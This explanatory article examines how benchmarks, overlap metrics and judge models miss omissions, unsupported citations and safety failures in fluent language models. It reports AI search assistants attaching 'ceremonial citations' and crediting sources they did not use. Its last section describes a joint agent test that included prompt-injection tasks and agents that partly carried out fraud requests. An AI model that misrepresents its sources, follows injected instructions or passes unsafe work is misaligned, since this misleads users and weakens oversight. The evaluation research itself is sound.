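# Why automated benchmarks miss failures of trust, safety and transparency in fluent language models, and what human evaluators add

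## How language models are scored, and where fluency gets in the way

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text a person gives it. Researchers measure how well a model works by giving it tasks and scoring its replies. In an automated benchmark, the tasks are fixed in advance, and a program or a second model, not a person, scores each reply. Developers report benchmark results when they release a model, and buyers rely on those results when they choose one.

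Current models write well on almost any subject. Fluency means how natural, well formed and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true, safe or complete. Researchers deliberately score fluency separately from truth. Under the grading instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), for example, a factually wrong sentence "can still be fluent if it reads smoothly".

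An invented case shows why fluency should be judged separately from content. A man who has just lost his job asks a chatbot whether he can claim a local rent grant. To qualify, he must rent his home, have less than 10,000 in savings, have lived in the district for a year and apply within 30 days of losing his job. The chatbot explains the first three conditions correctly, in clear and friendly prose, and tells him that he seems to qualify, but it never mentions the 30-day deadline.

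### Three ways to turn an answer into a score

Most benchmarks compare the reply with a fixed answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found that 81.3% used exact matching and 40.7% used nothing else. The method suits multiple-choice questions, sums and short factual replies. A test item on the rent grant might describe the man's circumstances and ask whether he is eligible, yes or no. The program finds "yes" in the chatbot's reply, matches it to the "yes" in the answer key and awards full marks. It ignores the rest of the reply, so leaving out the deadline does not lower the score. A separate item about the deadline would catch the omission, but only if the test's author had thought to write one.

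Under exact matching, a blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported an argument by OpenAI researchers that such tests reward guessing, so companies that tune for high scores end up with models that are good at taking tests.

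Summaries and translations have no single correct wording, so researchers have traditionally scored them by their overlap with a reference text written by a person. A program counts the words and short word sequences (n-grams) that the reply shares with the reference. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, computes the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, usually includes the share of the reference that appears in the reply.

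Suppose the reference answer on the rent grant is 200 words long, and its last sentence, ten words long, gives the deadline. A reply that leaves out that sentence but is otherwise identical contains 190 of the 200 words, or 95%, and every word in it matches the reference. A reply that keeps the sentence but gives 90 days instead of 30 matches 199 words, or 99.5%. A careful paraphrase that gets everything right, including the deadline, could score well below both. Omitting the deadline lowers the chatbot's score by an amount that depends on the length of the missing sentence, regardless of how much the man could lose.

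*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) attributes the weakness to weighting every part of the text equally, although a few words may carry most of the meaning. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) gives an example in which a few added negations reverse a summary's meaning but its score stays high. The same paper found that, on a standard set of sentence pairs, ROUGE correlated with people's judgements of similarity at only 0.47, and BLEU at 0.31.

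Using a judge model, a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs, avoids the problem of wording. The judge may give a verdict, assign a score from 0 to 10 or choose between two replies, and its instructions may include a source document to check against. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a judge model, but their review stops at 2024. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call judge models the dominant way of evaluating language models.

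A judge model with the grant rules in its prompt has the information it needs to spot the missing deadline, but it may still miss it. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes from recorded or scripted consultations. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single known error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202. They measured how often a judge model gave the flawed note the lower score, which would be 0.50 by chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

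In real use, a judge has no flawless version of the same note for comparison, and judges did worse without one. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with something missing and 6.5% of the complete ones. Judges told to check completeness as well, and to answer yes or no, flagged many more notes, including 40 to 42% of the incomplete ones and about 32% of the complete ones.

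Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the judge can compare a false statement with the source, while an omission leaves no text to compare. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had found something similar in an easier setting in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original document and a shortened copy and asked for the missing lines. The best model averaged 71.2 on the F1 score, which combines how many of the missing lines a model found with how many of its answers were right. When the researchers inserted stray lines into poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5. Marking each gap with a placeholder also raised scores sharply, which fits the idea that the models needed some text to focus on.

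Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the judge first list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note, but the judge still missed most omissions. Working fact by fact, it caught 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Doing the whole task in a single prompt, it caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

These figures have to be read with some caution. Fox and colleagues run such judges commercially, and they tested the eight designs with the model's extended reasoning switched off. A judge from a second model family caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, although it too did far better on added and altered content. Planted errors also seldom resemble real systems' errors, and none of the benchmark's cut-off scores carried over to 261 notes from commercial products. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022),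 a survey, raised the same problem with planted errors for older measures. Even so, the rent-grant reply would probably pass an ordinary judge model, since every sentence in it agrees with the rules.

### The argument from fluency

Concern about fluency predates chatbots, and there is clear early evidence for it in machine translation. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) compared two German–English systems trained on medical text, one of the older statistical type and one neural, on unfamiliar material such as software manuals, legal texts and film subtitles. Their average BLEU scores were nearly equal, at 11.8 and 11.7. One of the researchers then read samples of the output without knowing which system had produced them, and found that 4% of the statistical system's translations were at least partly fluent but wrong, compared with 35% of the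 neural system's. For example, the neural system translated a line of dialogue about being subtle as a fluent sentence about patients with kidney disease.

The older system made plenty of mistakes, but usually in broken English, which gave readers a reason to doubt the answer. A model that writes well about everything may still make mistakes, but readers no longer have that clue. Any scorer that relies on surface quality, knowingly or not, will then give good and bad answers much the same mark.

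By 2021 the mistakes had become harder to find by reading alone. For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained crowd workers to mark every problem they could find in 1,300 paragraphs of news-style text, some written by people and some by models up to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest at the time. Larger models made fewer common-sense and factual errors, though human text still had the fewest. The workers also marked claims that a reader would have to look up before believing, and human-written articles contained the most of these. Good prose contains many specific claims that readers can't check from the text alone, and a model that imitates good prose will produce them too.

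How much fluency can mislead a benchmark depends on the scoring method. Exact matching ignores style, so the rent-grant reply passed that test because of a gap in the answer key. Overlap measures reward shared words, regardless of how well the answer is written. The concern applies most to judge models, which do process the prose and have measurable biases, such as a preference in some of them for whichever answer comes first. Yet the judges in the clinical study were fairly good at spotting false statements in well-written notes. They were weaker at spotting missing content, which can occur just as easily in a clumsy note. Polish may make an omission harder to suspect, but the study did not vary the quality of the writing, so it cannot show this. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests models in several languages, adds another reason for judges to pass bad work, since models that write a language fluently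 still tend to accept faulty sentences in it when asked to check them.

Human readers also take good writing as a sign of competence. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people a series of machine translations, each followed by a correct human version. Trust in the system fell sharply after a garbled translation, but the effect of a fluent, misleading one did not differ significantly from that of a good one. This was a pilot with a single misleading example, and the researchers did not check whether people had noticed the discrepancy. Expertise helps only partly. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted errors. Unlike the judge models, they were not especially prone to missing omissions.

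### Trust, safety and transparency as things to measure

The missing deadline is a failure of all three qualities, and none of them lies wholly in the text.

Trust is the easiest to observe. A researcher can ask people how much they trust a system, watch whether they use it when they could do the task themselves, or let them bet on its answers; Martindale and Carpuat describe a route-planning experiment that did all three. The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a model's answers to the degree that they are reliable, so more trust is not always better. If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions about the grant correctly, a person who acts on every answer trusts it too much in 20 cases, and a person who ignores it loses 80 good answers. The same replies can produce either result, depending on what the reader already knows.

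A safety failure is an output, or an omission from one, that makes harm to the user or others more likely. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that safety depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and in what setting. In the rent grant example, a benefits adviser who reads the chatbot's reply will know the missing deadline, but the man who lost his job may miss it and lose the money. Evaluators who count unsafe replies must therefore decide whose harm to include. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), most safety evaluations score single replies to prompts written by researchers, so they leave the user out.

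Transparency here means whether users can check where an answer came from, how it was reached and how certain it is, not what a company discloses about its products. One measurable part is whether a model reliably admits the gaps in its knowledge, which *DICE* (Shrivastava and Aoyagui, 2025) calls epistemic honesty. The paper adds that a model that hesitates too often is impractical to use, so a test has to count needless refusals as well as confident guesses. Another part is whether a reader can follow an answer back to its source. A link to the grant regulations helps someone who can understand regulations but does very little for many claimants.

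A benchmark for any of these needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to justify tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues apply it to benchmarks by separating the phenomenon, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems and the metric is an exact match on the final answer. A benchmark can fail because the task represents the phenomenon poorly or because the metric scores the task poorly. A "benefits advice" test made up of yes-or-no eligibility questions is easy to score accurately, but the task leaves out much of what advice is for.

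*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks from the original psychological work. Tests of the same quality should give scores that rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Researchers can use the second check to test whether fluency affects scores. If a model's "safety" score goes up whenever its prose improves but its conduct stays the same, the test is partly measuring prose.

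Such checks are not routine. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Where papers defined what they were measuring, almost half the definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the private tests that companies run.

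### What people add, and in which role

A human-in-the-loop evaluation is any evaluation in which people's judgements or results form part of the measurement. People can have very different roles in it. Raters without special training in the subject score or compare outputs, as the crowd workers did for Dou and colleagues. Expert graders do the same using professional knowledge. Participants use the model for a task, and the researcher measures how well they do.

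The rent grant example shows how these evaluators differ. A rater would probably like the reply. A benefits adviser grading it as an expert has a good chance of noticing that the deadline is missing. A study with participants does not rely on anyone noticing the omission, because researchers can record how many people filed a valid claim within 30 days. That result comes closest to what matters, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and if claims arrive late, researchers cannot tell why from the number alone.

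Reference answers written by experts need checking too. Fox and colleagues had hoped to use clinicians' notes as the correct answers for their benchmark, and compared 98 of them with transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 differed materially from the transcripts, averaging 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these discrepancies reflect a strict standard, since a good clinician may leave things out deliberately. Even so, scoring a model against those notes would have penalized it for accurate output that differed from them.

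In red teaming, human testers deliberately try to make a system fail, often by playing a hostile user, and record what worked. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar, who run an organisation that carries out such evaluations, recommend starting with red teaming to find out where a system breaks, then using benchmarks once it is clear what needs measuring. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little indication of how often ordinary users will meet it. *Towards interactive evaluations* notes that these campaigns tend to assume malicious intent. In the rent-grant case, a man asks the chatbot a sensible question and gets a pleasant answer. A team looking for ways to extract dangerous instructions would have no reason to try that question.

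### When two graders agree

Human grades are expensive, so developers usually collect a limited number, check how often a judge model gives the same verdict, and let the judge grade the rest. But a high rate of agreement can hide disagreement about which answers are unsafe. Suppose a person and a judge model each grade 100 answers, and each calls 10 unsafe. If they give the same verdict on 88, the judge flagged only 4 of the 10 answers that the person called unsafe.

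| | Judge model: unsafe | Judge model: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: unsafe | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Person: safe | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge missed 6 of the 10 answers that the person considered unsafe. Raw agreement is still high, at 88%, almost entirely because both found the same 84 answers harmless.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

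κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.88, and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders used each label as often as they did but assigned the labels at random. They would both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the answers and both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that called every answer safe would have higher raw agreement, 90%, despite missing all ten unsafe answers, but its kappa would be 0.

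Norman and colleagues tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 comparisons between pairs of replies with human verdicts, and found that every model's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that gap may exist because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people scored as ties. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

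Kappa can be misleading when one label is rare, as in safety work. Chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply, even between graders who agree on nearly everything. For that reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong measure when the correct labels are known, because the aim is then to find the judge that is right most often on both kinds of answer. If the person's verdicts above are correct, the judge identified 40% of the unsafe answers and 93% of the safe ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 67%, while a judge that called everything safe would score 50%.

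## AI search answers whose citations do not support them

An ordinary search engine lists pages for the user to read. An AI search engine, also called a generative search engine, passes the pages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer and usually attaches numbered links to its sentences. The links should make the answer transparent, because a reader can check each claim against an outside document, which nobody can do with a model's explanation of its own reasoning. But this works only if the linked pages support the claims.

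Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested whether citations supported the answers when these products were new. In February and March 2023 they asked Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat 1,450 questions each. The questions included old Google searches, recent posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. They hired 34 raters through Amazon's crowd-work site and trained them on sample answers. Raters scored how fluent and helpful each answer seemed before opening the cited pages to check what they supported.

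### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement and counted every sentence that made a claim about the outside world, even an obvious one. They left out only remarks such as an offer to explain further.

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. A citation counts if its page supports the whole sentence. If no single cited page does, a citation also counts when its page supports part of the sentence and the other cited pages support the rest.

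Suppose the man in the rent-grant example asks an AI search engine about the grant and gets four sentences with five citations, which lead to pages A to D.

| Sentence in the answer | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must rent your home and have less than 10,000 in savings. | A, B | A gives the renting rule, B the savings limit | Yes | 2 of 2 |
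| You must have lived in the district for a year. | A, C | A gives the rule, C is about parking permits | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| You have 90 days to apply after losing your job. | D | D gives the deadline as 30 days | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most people get a decision within two weeks. | None | – | No | – |

The citations support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Liu and colleagues also combine recall and precision into citation F1, their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

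These scores miss some failures. The wrong deadline could make the man lose his grant, but it lowers recall by the same amount as the harmless guess about waiting times. If the engine left the deadline out, recall would rise to 67% and precision to 75%, but the answer would not tell him about the deadline. If page D were out of date and still gave 90 days, the wrong deadline would count as supported. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they measured whether readers can check a claim, not whether it is true.

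### The engines that pleased raters most cited worst

On average across the four engines, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Both figures varied widely between engines.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency (out of 5) | Perceived utility (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
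| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |

YouChat got the highest ratings for both fluency and usefulness, although its citations supported only about one sentence in nine. The same people who gave those ratings then found that the support was missing. They could detect the failure by checking the citations but not by reading the answer alone, just as raters who only read can miss factual errors. A study that collected only the fluency and usefulness ratings would have used human evaluators and still ranked the engines in almost the reverse order of their citation precision.

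Precision fell as perceived utility rose, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying, because a sentence lifted from a page nearly always matches that page but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution, which scored well for precision and badly for usefulness. An engine that departs further from its sources has more freedom to write a relevant answer, but also to add claims the sources don't contain.

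The correlation is based on only four points, one average per engine, and copying does not explain every difference between the engines. Perplexity.ai copied the least of the four, as measured by BLEU overlap with the supporting passages, but its citations were more precise than YouChat's.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested the idea under tighter control. For each question, they produced five kinds of answer from the same source passages. One was a list of excerpts. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other four: an answer assembled from quotations, a close paraphrase, a condensed version and a freer answer. As the answers moved away from the sources' wording, perceived utility rose by up to 200% and the proportion of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%. Differences between search engines can't explain these changes, because the sources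 were the same. The study's design caused some of the fall, though, because the researchers told GPT-4 to add information to the freest version.

### News answers graded by journalists

The most extensive recent evidence comes from expert graders. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to the broadcaster's reporting.

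The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for missing context. These figures are not comparable with those from 2023, because the journalists graded whole answers and Liu's raters graded sentences.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18 to 22%, so a test that scored only accuracy would have shown little difference between Gemini and the others, even though 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page.

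Gemini also tended to name a source in its prose without linking to it. Its answer to a question about the Los Angeles fires credited the Canadian broadcaster CBC several times, but none of its five links led to CBC. The journalists found such unsupported or uncheckable attributions in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The study may have encouraged them, because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by crediting the broadcaster without actually using its material. Questions without that request might produce fewer such attributions.

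The other assistants tended to include links that suggested thorough research but did not support their claims. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations". Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three. The rest included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told Yle that he was still pope and cited Wikipedia's article about Yle.

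The graders had a stake in the results because they work for organisations whose reporting these products reuse, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media companies suing OpenAI. However, anyone can check whether a link is missing, and the study also reports improvement. In the BBC's share of the work, the proportion of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a first round, with answers from December 2024, to 37%. That comparison covers only 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the later one, and the first round used paid versions of some assistants.

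The broadcasters hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by DW, the German broadcaster that took part. People were still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

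*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a smaller British project by the charity Full Fact, covers newer answers. The charity's fact-checkers asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 and graded the answers. Many were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. However, the chatbots did not consistently attribute claims to sources.

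One error in the project shows how hard a figure can be to trace, because only someone who reconstructed the calculation could tell what had gone wrong. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the project, Gemini said on 4 August that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. The fact-checkers found that it had taken a running total of 14,526 and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. Both numbers were real and the subtraction was correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result wrongly included that day's arrivals.

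### Handing the check to a judge model

A program can follow the procedure that Liu's raters used because the steps are well defined. It splits the answer into claims, fetches each cited page and asks a judge model whether the page's text supports the claim. It then calculates recall and precision. Judge models should do this better than they find omissions, which Fox and colleagues' judges did badly, because here they are given a specific statement to look for.

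A short program can detect some sourcing failures without a judge by counting links and testing whether they work. This would have caught the invented web addresses that the EBU's journalists found. Invented sources may also be becoming less common. UA.News' *Nowe modele AI niemal przestały wymyślać odwołania akademickie* summarises an analysis, reported by *Nature*, that found newer models had almost stopped making up academic references. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and it does not cover real pages that fail to support a claim.

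How well AI judges agree with people on whether a citation supports an answer varies a lot from study to study. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) used 45 submissions to TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards institute. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched a person's verdict exactly in 56% of cases when the person judged from scratch. Agreement rose to 72% when people started from a model's verdicts and corrected them, though some of that rise may come from people leaving suggested verdicts unchanged. Most disagreements were over partial support.

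GPT-4o's mistakes explain only part of the low figure. Another person who judged the disputed cases afresh agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge. The paper notes that some human mistakes came from not reading the passages carefully.

Tests in 2026 have mostly found closer agreement. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three newer judges with a person who labelled 101 claims as supported or unsupported. The judges agreed with the person on 90.1 to 95.0% of the claims. Of the 46 claims the person found unsupported, Google's Gemini-3 Flash missed none and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 missed one. Two people who labelled a separate set of 49 claims agreed on only 87.8%.

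Part of the improvement over TREC probably came from an easier task, since these judges chose between two verdicts and had no category for partial support. The sample was also small. Gemini-3 Flash was right about all of the roughly 50 claims it passed, but that result is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) kept the category of partial support and still found high agreement between its judge and two annotators. Each medical claim came with a word-for-word quotation, so the judge had only a short passage to read. On 70 pairs of claims and quotations, the judge agreed with one annotator 91.4% of the time and with the other 88.6%, while the annotators agreed with each other 91.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for all three comparisons. Whenever the judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge was stricter.

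The opposite happened with "deep research" tools, which search at length and write reports. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers in language processing and AI checked 80 claims and their citations. They marked a claim as fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it. The judge model agreed with them on 69% of claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the model passed a claim that the researcher did not, so by the researchers' standard it was too lenient on roughly a quarter of all the claims. Some of the disagreement came from the reports themselves, since agreement rose to 75% when the results excluded Elicit, a tool whose claims often confused the researchers.

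The two studies used different judges and different material, so the contrast has no single proven cause. A plausible one is that some claims are harder to compare with their evidence. A judge can compare a sentence with a short quotation almost word by word. But a claim in a research report may combine several points from long papers, and a judge that finds most of them can easily pass the whole claim. If so, an automatic monitor would pass unsupported claims most often in the answers that readers find hardest to check.

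Cheaper models can also judge well when people have done the preparatory work. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini sorted citation failures into categories on five dimensions. Its kappa against the majority of three annotators was 0.79 to 0.88. The annotators agreed closely, which suggests that the categories were clear. For two of the dimensions, panels of ten specialists per field had checked the scoring tables.

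### What checking costs a reader

Liu and colleagues' raters, who were trained and paid, needed about four minutes to evaluate an answer with citations, including rating its fluency and usefulness. A reader who wants a quick answer has much less reason to spend that long on it.

Verifying cited information also takes longer as answers move away from their sources' wording, up to three times as long in a study by Worledge and colleagues. A reader only has to check that a quotation is not out of context, but for a paraphrase must also decide whether it still means the same thing.

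Unsupported claims are especially slow to check because a reader has to read the whole page before concluding that the claim isn't there. A journalist at the Swiss broadcaster SRF found it nearly impossible to verify ChatGPT's answer about Chinese exports because neither of its sources contained many of the figures. If a source is behind a paywall, the reader may be unable to check the claim at all.

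Most people probably never check the citations. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. For everyone else, a citation can raise trust without helping them judge whether the answer deserves it, because a link that supports the claim looks the same as one that doesn't. Putting a short quotation beside each claim would make checking easier for readers, and the results from the medical study suggest it would also make checking easier for a judge model.

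### What people had to find, and what a program can watch

People had to find this failure by opening the cited pages, because in 2023 the answers and their ratings both looked fine. People also had to decide what counts as full support and how to score a citation that supports half a sentence. With those rules in place, machines can do much of the routine work. A program can flag dead links, answers without links, and sentences that credit a broadcaster but link elsewhere. A judge model can check more claims against the cited pages than any team of raters could. People still need to spot-check its judgments regularly, especially on partial support and long sources, and they need enough time to read the pages.

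A page can support a sentence without being a suitable source for it. Copilot's answer to the BBC relied on a 2006 BBC article to state that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". Perplexity's answer to Radio France repeated an opinion about Tesla owners from a satirical column without indicating that it was satire. Gemini's answer about how long Vladimir Putin had been president relied on the Kremlin and a Russian embassy, which do not mention the constitutional changes that kept him in office. A judge that checked only whether the page supports the sentence could pass all three answers.

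The journalists caught these faults because they knew the subject, the date or the publication. The EBU has since published a detailed list of such faults for developers, and a judge model could look for some of them, such as an old article cited for a claim about the present. Finding others takes local knowledge. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited the same site on why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits. Journalists at the Czech broadcaster ČRo objected because they knew that Czech military intelligence had identified the site as a source of Russian disinformation.

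## Automatic safety judges compared with human graders

A judge model that checks a citation can compare the claim with the cited page, but a safety judge has no such source and usually works only from a prompt, a reply and a rubric (a written description of what counts as unsafe). According to Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, large safety tests still depend almost entirely on judge models because most safety questions have no single correct answer that a simpler program could check replies against.

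### From a risky prompt to a failure rate

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will help with fraud. The tester sends it a risky prompt, such as a request for a text message that pretends to be from a bank and asks a customer for her PIN. The chatbot replies that this would be illegal, then writes the message anyway. A judge model receives the prompt, the reply and a rubric that defines a reply as unsafe if it gives usable help with a crime. The judge should label this reply unsafe. After a few hundred prompts, the tester reports the share of replies judged unsafe as the failure rate.

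Ambiguous prompts and weak models can both distort the results of a safety test. For example, a prompt may ask an assistant to send medical details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Testers who disagree about whether that is harmful will also disagree about the reply. A weak model may give a harmless reply only because it could not do the task. Counting refusals does not solve these problems, because refusals are a poor measure of safety.

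The judge may also fail to follow the rubric. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges unusual safety policies, such as ones that allowed sexual content, but the judges mostly kept to the idea of safety they had learned in training. They were better at using new facts, and their average F1 score rose by 0.06, or about 10%, when the researchers explained recent slang and events that appeared in the prompts. A company that writes an unusual safety policy therefore can't assume its judge will apply it.

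Many automatic judges score harm on a scale instead of giving a yes or no, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measured how often assistants understood the danger in a request. Human graders put the rate at 66.2%. The automatic judge's scores gave 62.7% with a cut-off of 3 and 56.9% with a cut-off of 4.

Finally, an automatic judge can report the right failure rate even when many of its verdicts are wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the judge catches 70 of them but wrongly flags 30 safe ones, it reports a failure rate of 10%, which happens to be correct. If a worse model gives 300 unsafe replies out of 1,000, and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates, it catches 210 and wrongly flags about 23. It then reports 23% instead of 30%, and the tester can't detect the underestimate without checking some verdicts by hand.

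### A joint test in nine languages

A test of AI agents published in January 2026 ran into several of these problems. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account or a payment system, to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of AI safety institutes and other government-mandated offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

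The report identifies the models only by letter. Agent A was a larger, closed model, and agent B was a smaller one that anyone can download. Judge C was large and closed, while judge D was smaller and open, and its developer claims support only for English.

Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others were harmless requests that involved a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent passed if the attack failed. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agent passed these if it did the task safely or asked for clarification, and failed if it refused or could not use the tools.

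Staff at the institutes read the full record of each run, including the agent's stated reasoning and every tool call, and marked the run as a pass, a fail or impossible to grade. The organisers kept the automatic judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing the staff. Among gradable runs, judge C disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and judge D on 23 to 41%.

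The automatic judges tended to be more lenient than the human graders. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The human graders recognised the request as malicious, but the judges classified it as benign. In other cases the judge identified the request as harmful but passed an agent that had started the task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed those runs because the agent had already partly complied. One judge wrote that the agent had begun the task, but still recorded an "outright refusal".

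The overall tendency varies greatly by type of task. The Japanese team compared the pass rates given by one automatic judge with those given by human graders, with these results for English:

| Type of task | Agent | People's pass rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A | 49% | 66% |
| Harmful request | B | 33% | 53% |
| Harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction | A | 66% | 26% |
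| Harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction | B | 8% | 13% |
| Harmless request that needs care | A | 68% | 68% |
| Harmless request that needs care | B | 28% | 72% |

The automatic judge was more lenient than human graders on harmful requests, but much stricter than they were with agent A when a task contained a hidden instruction. On the requests that needed care, human graders rated agent A much higher than agent B, while the judge rated agent B slightly higher. Agent B often failed to operate its tools, so the judge may have passed runs that did no harm because the agent got nothing done.

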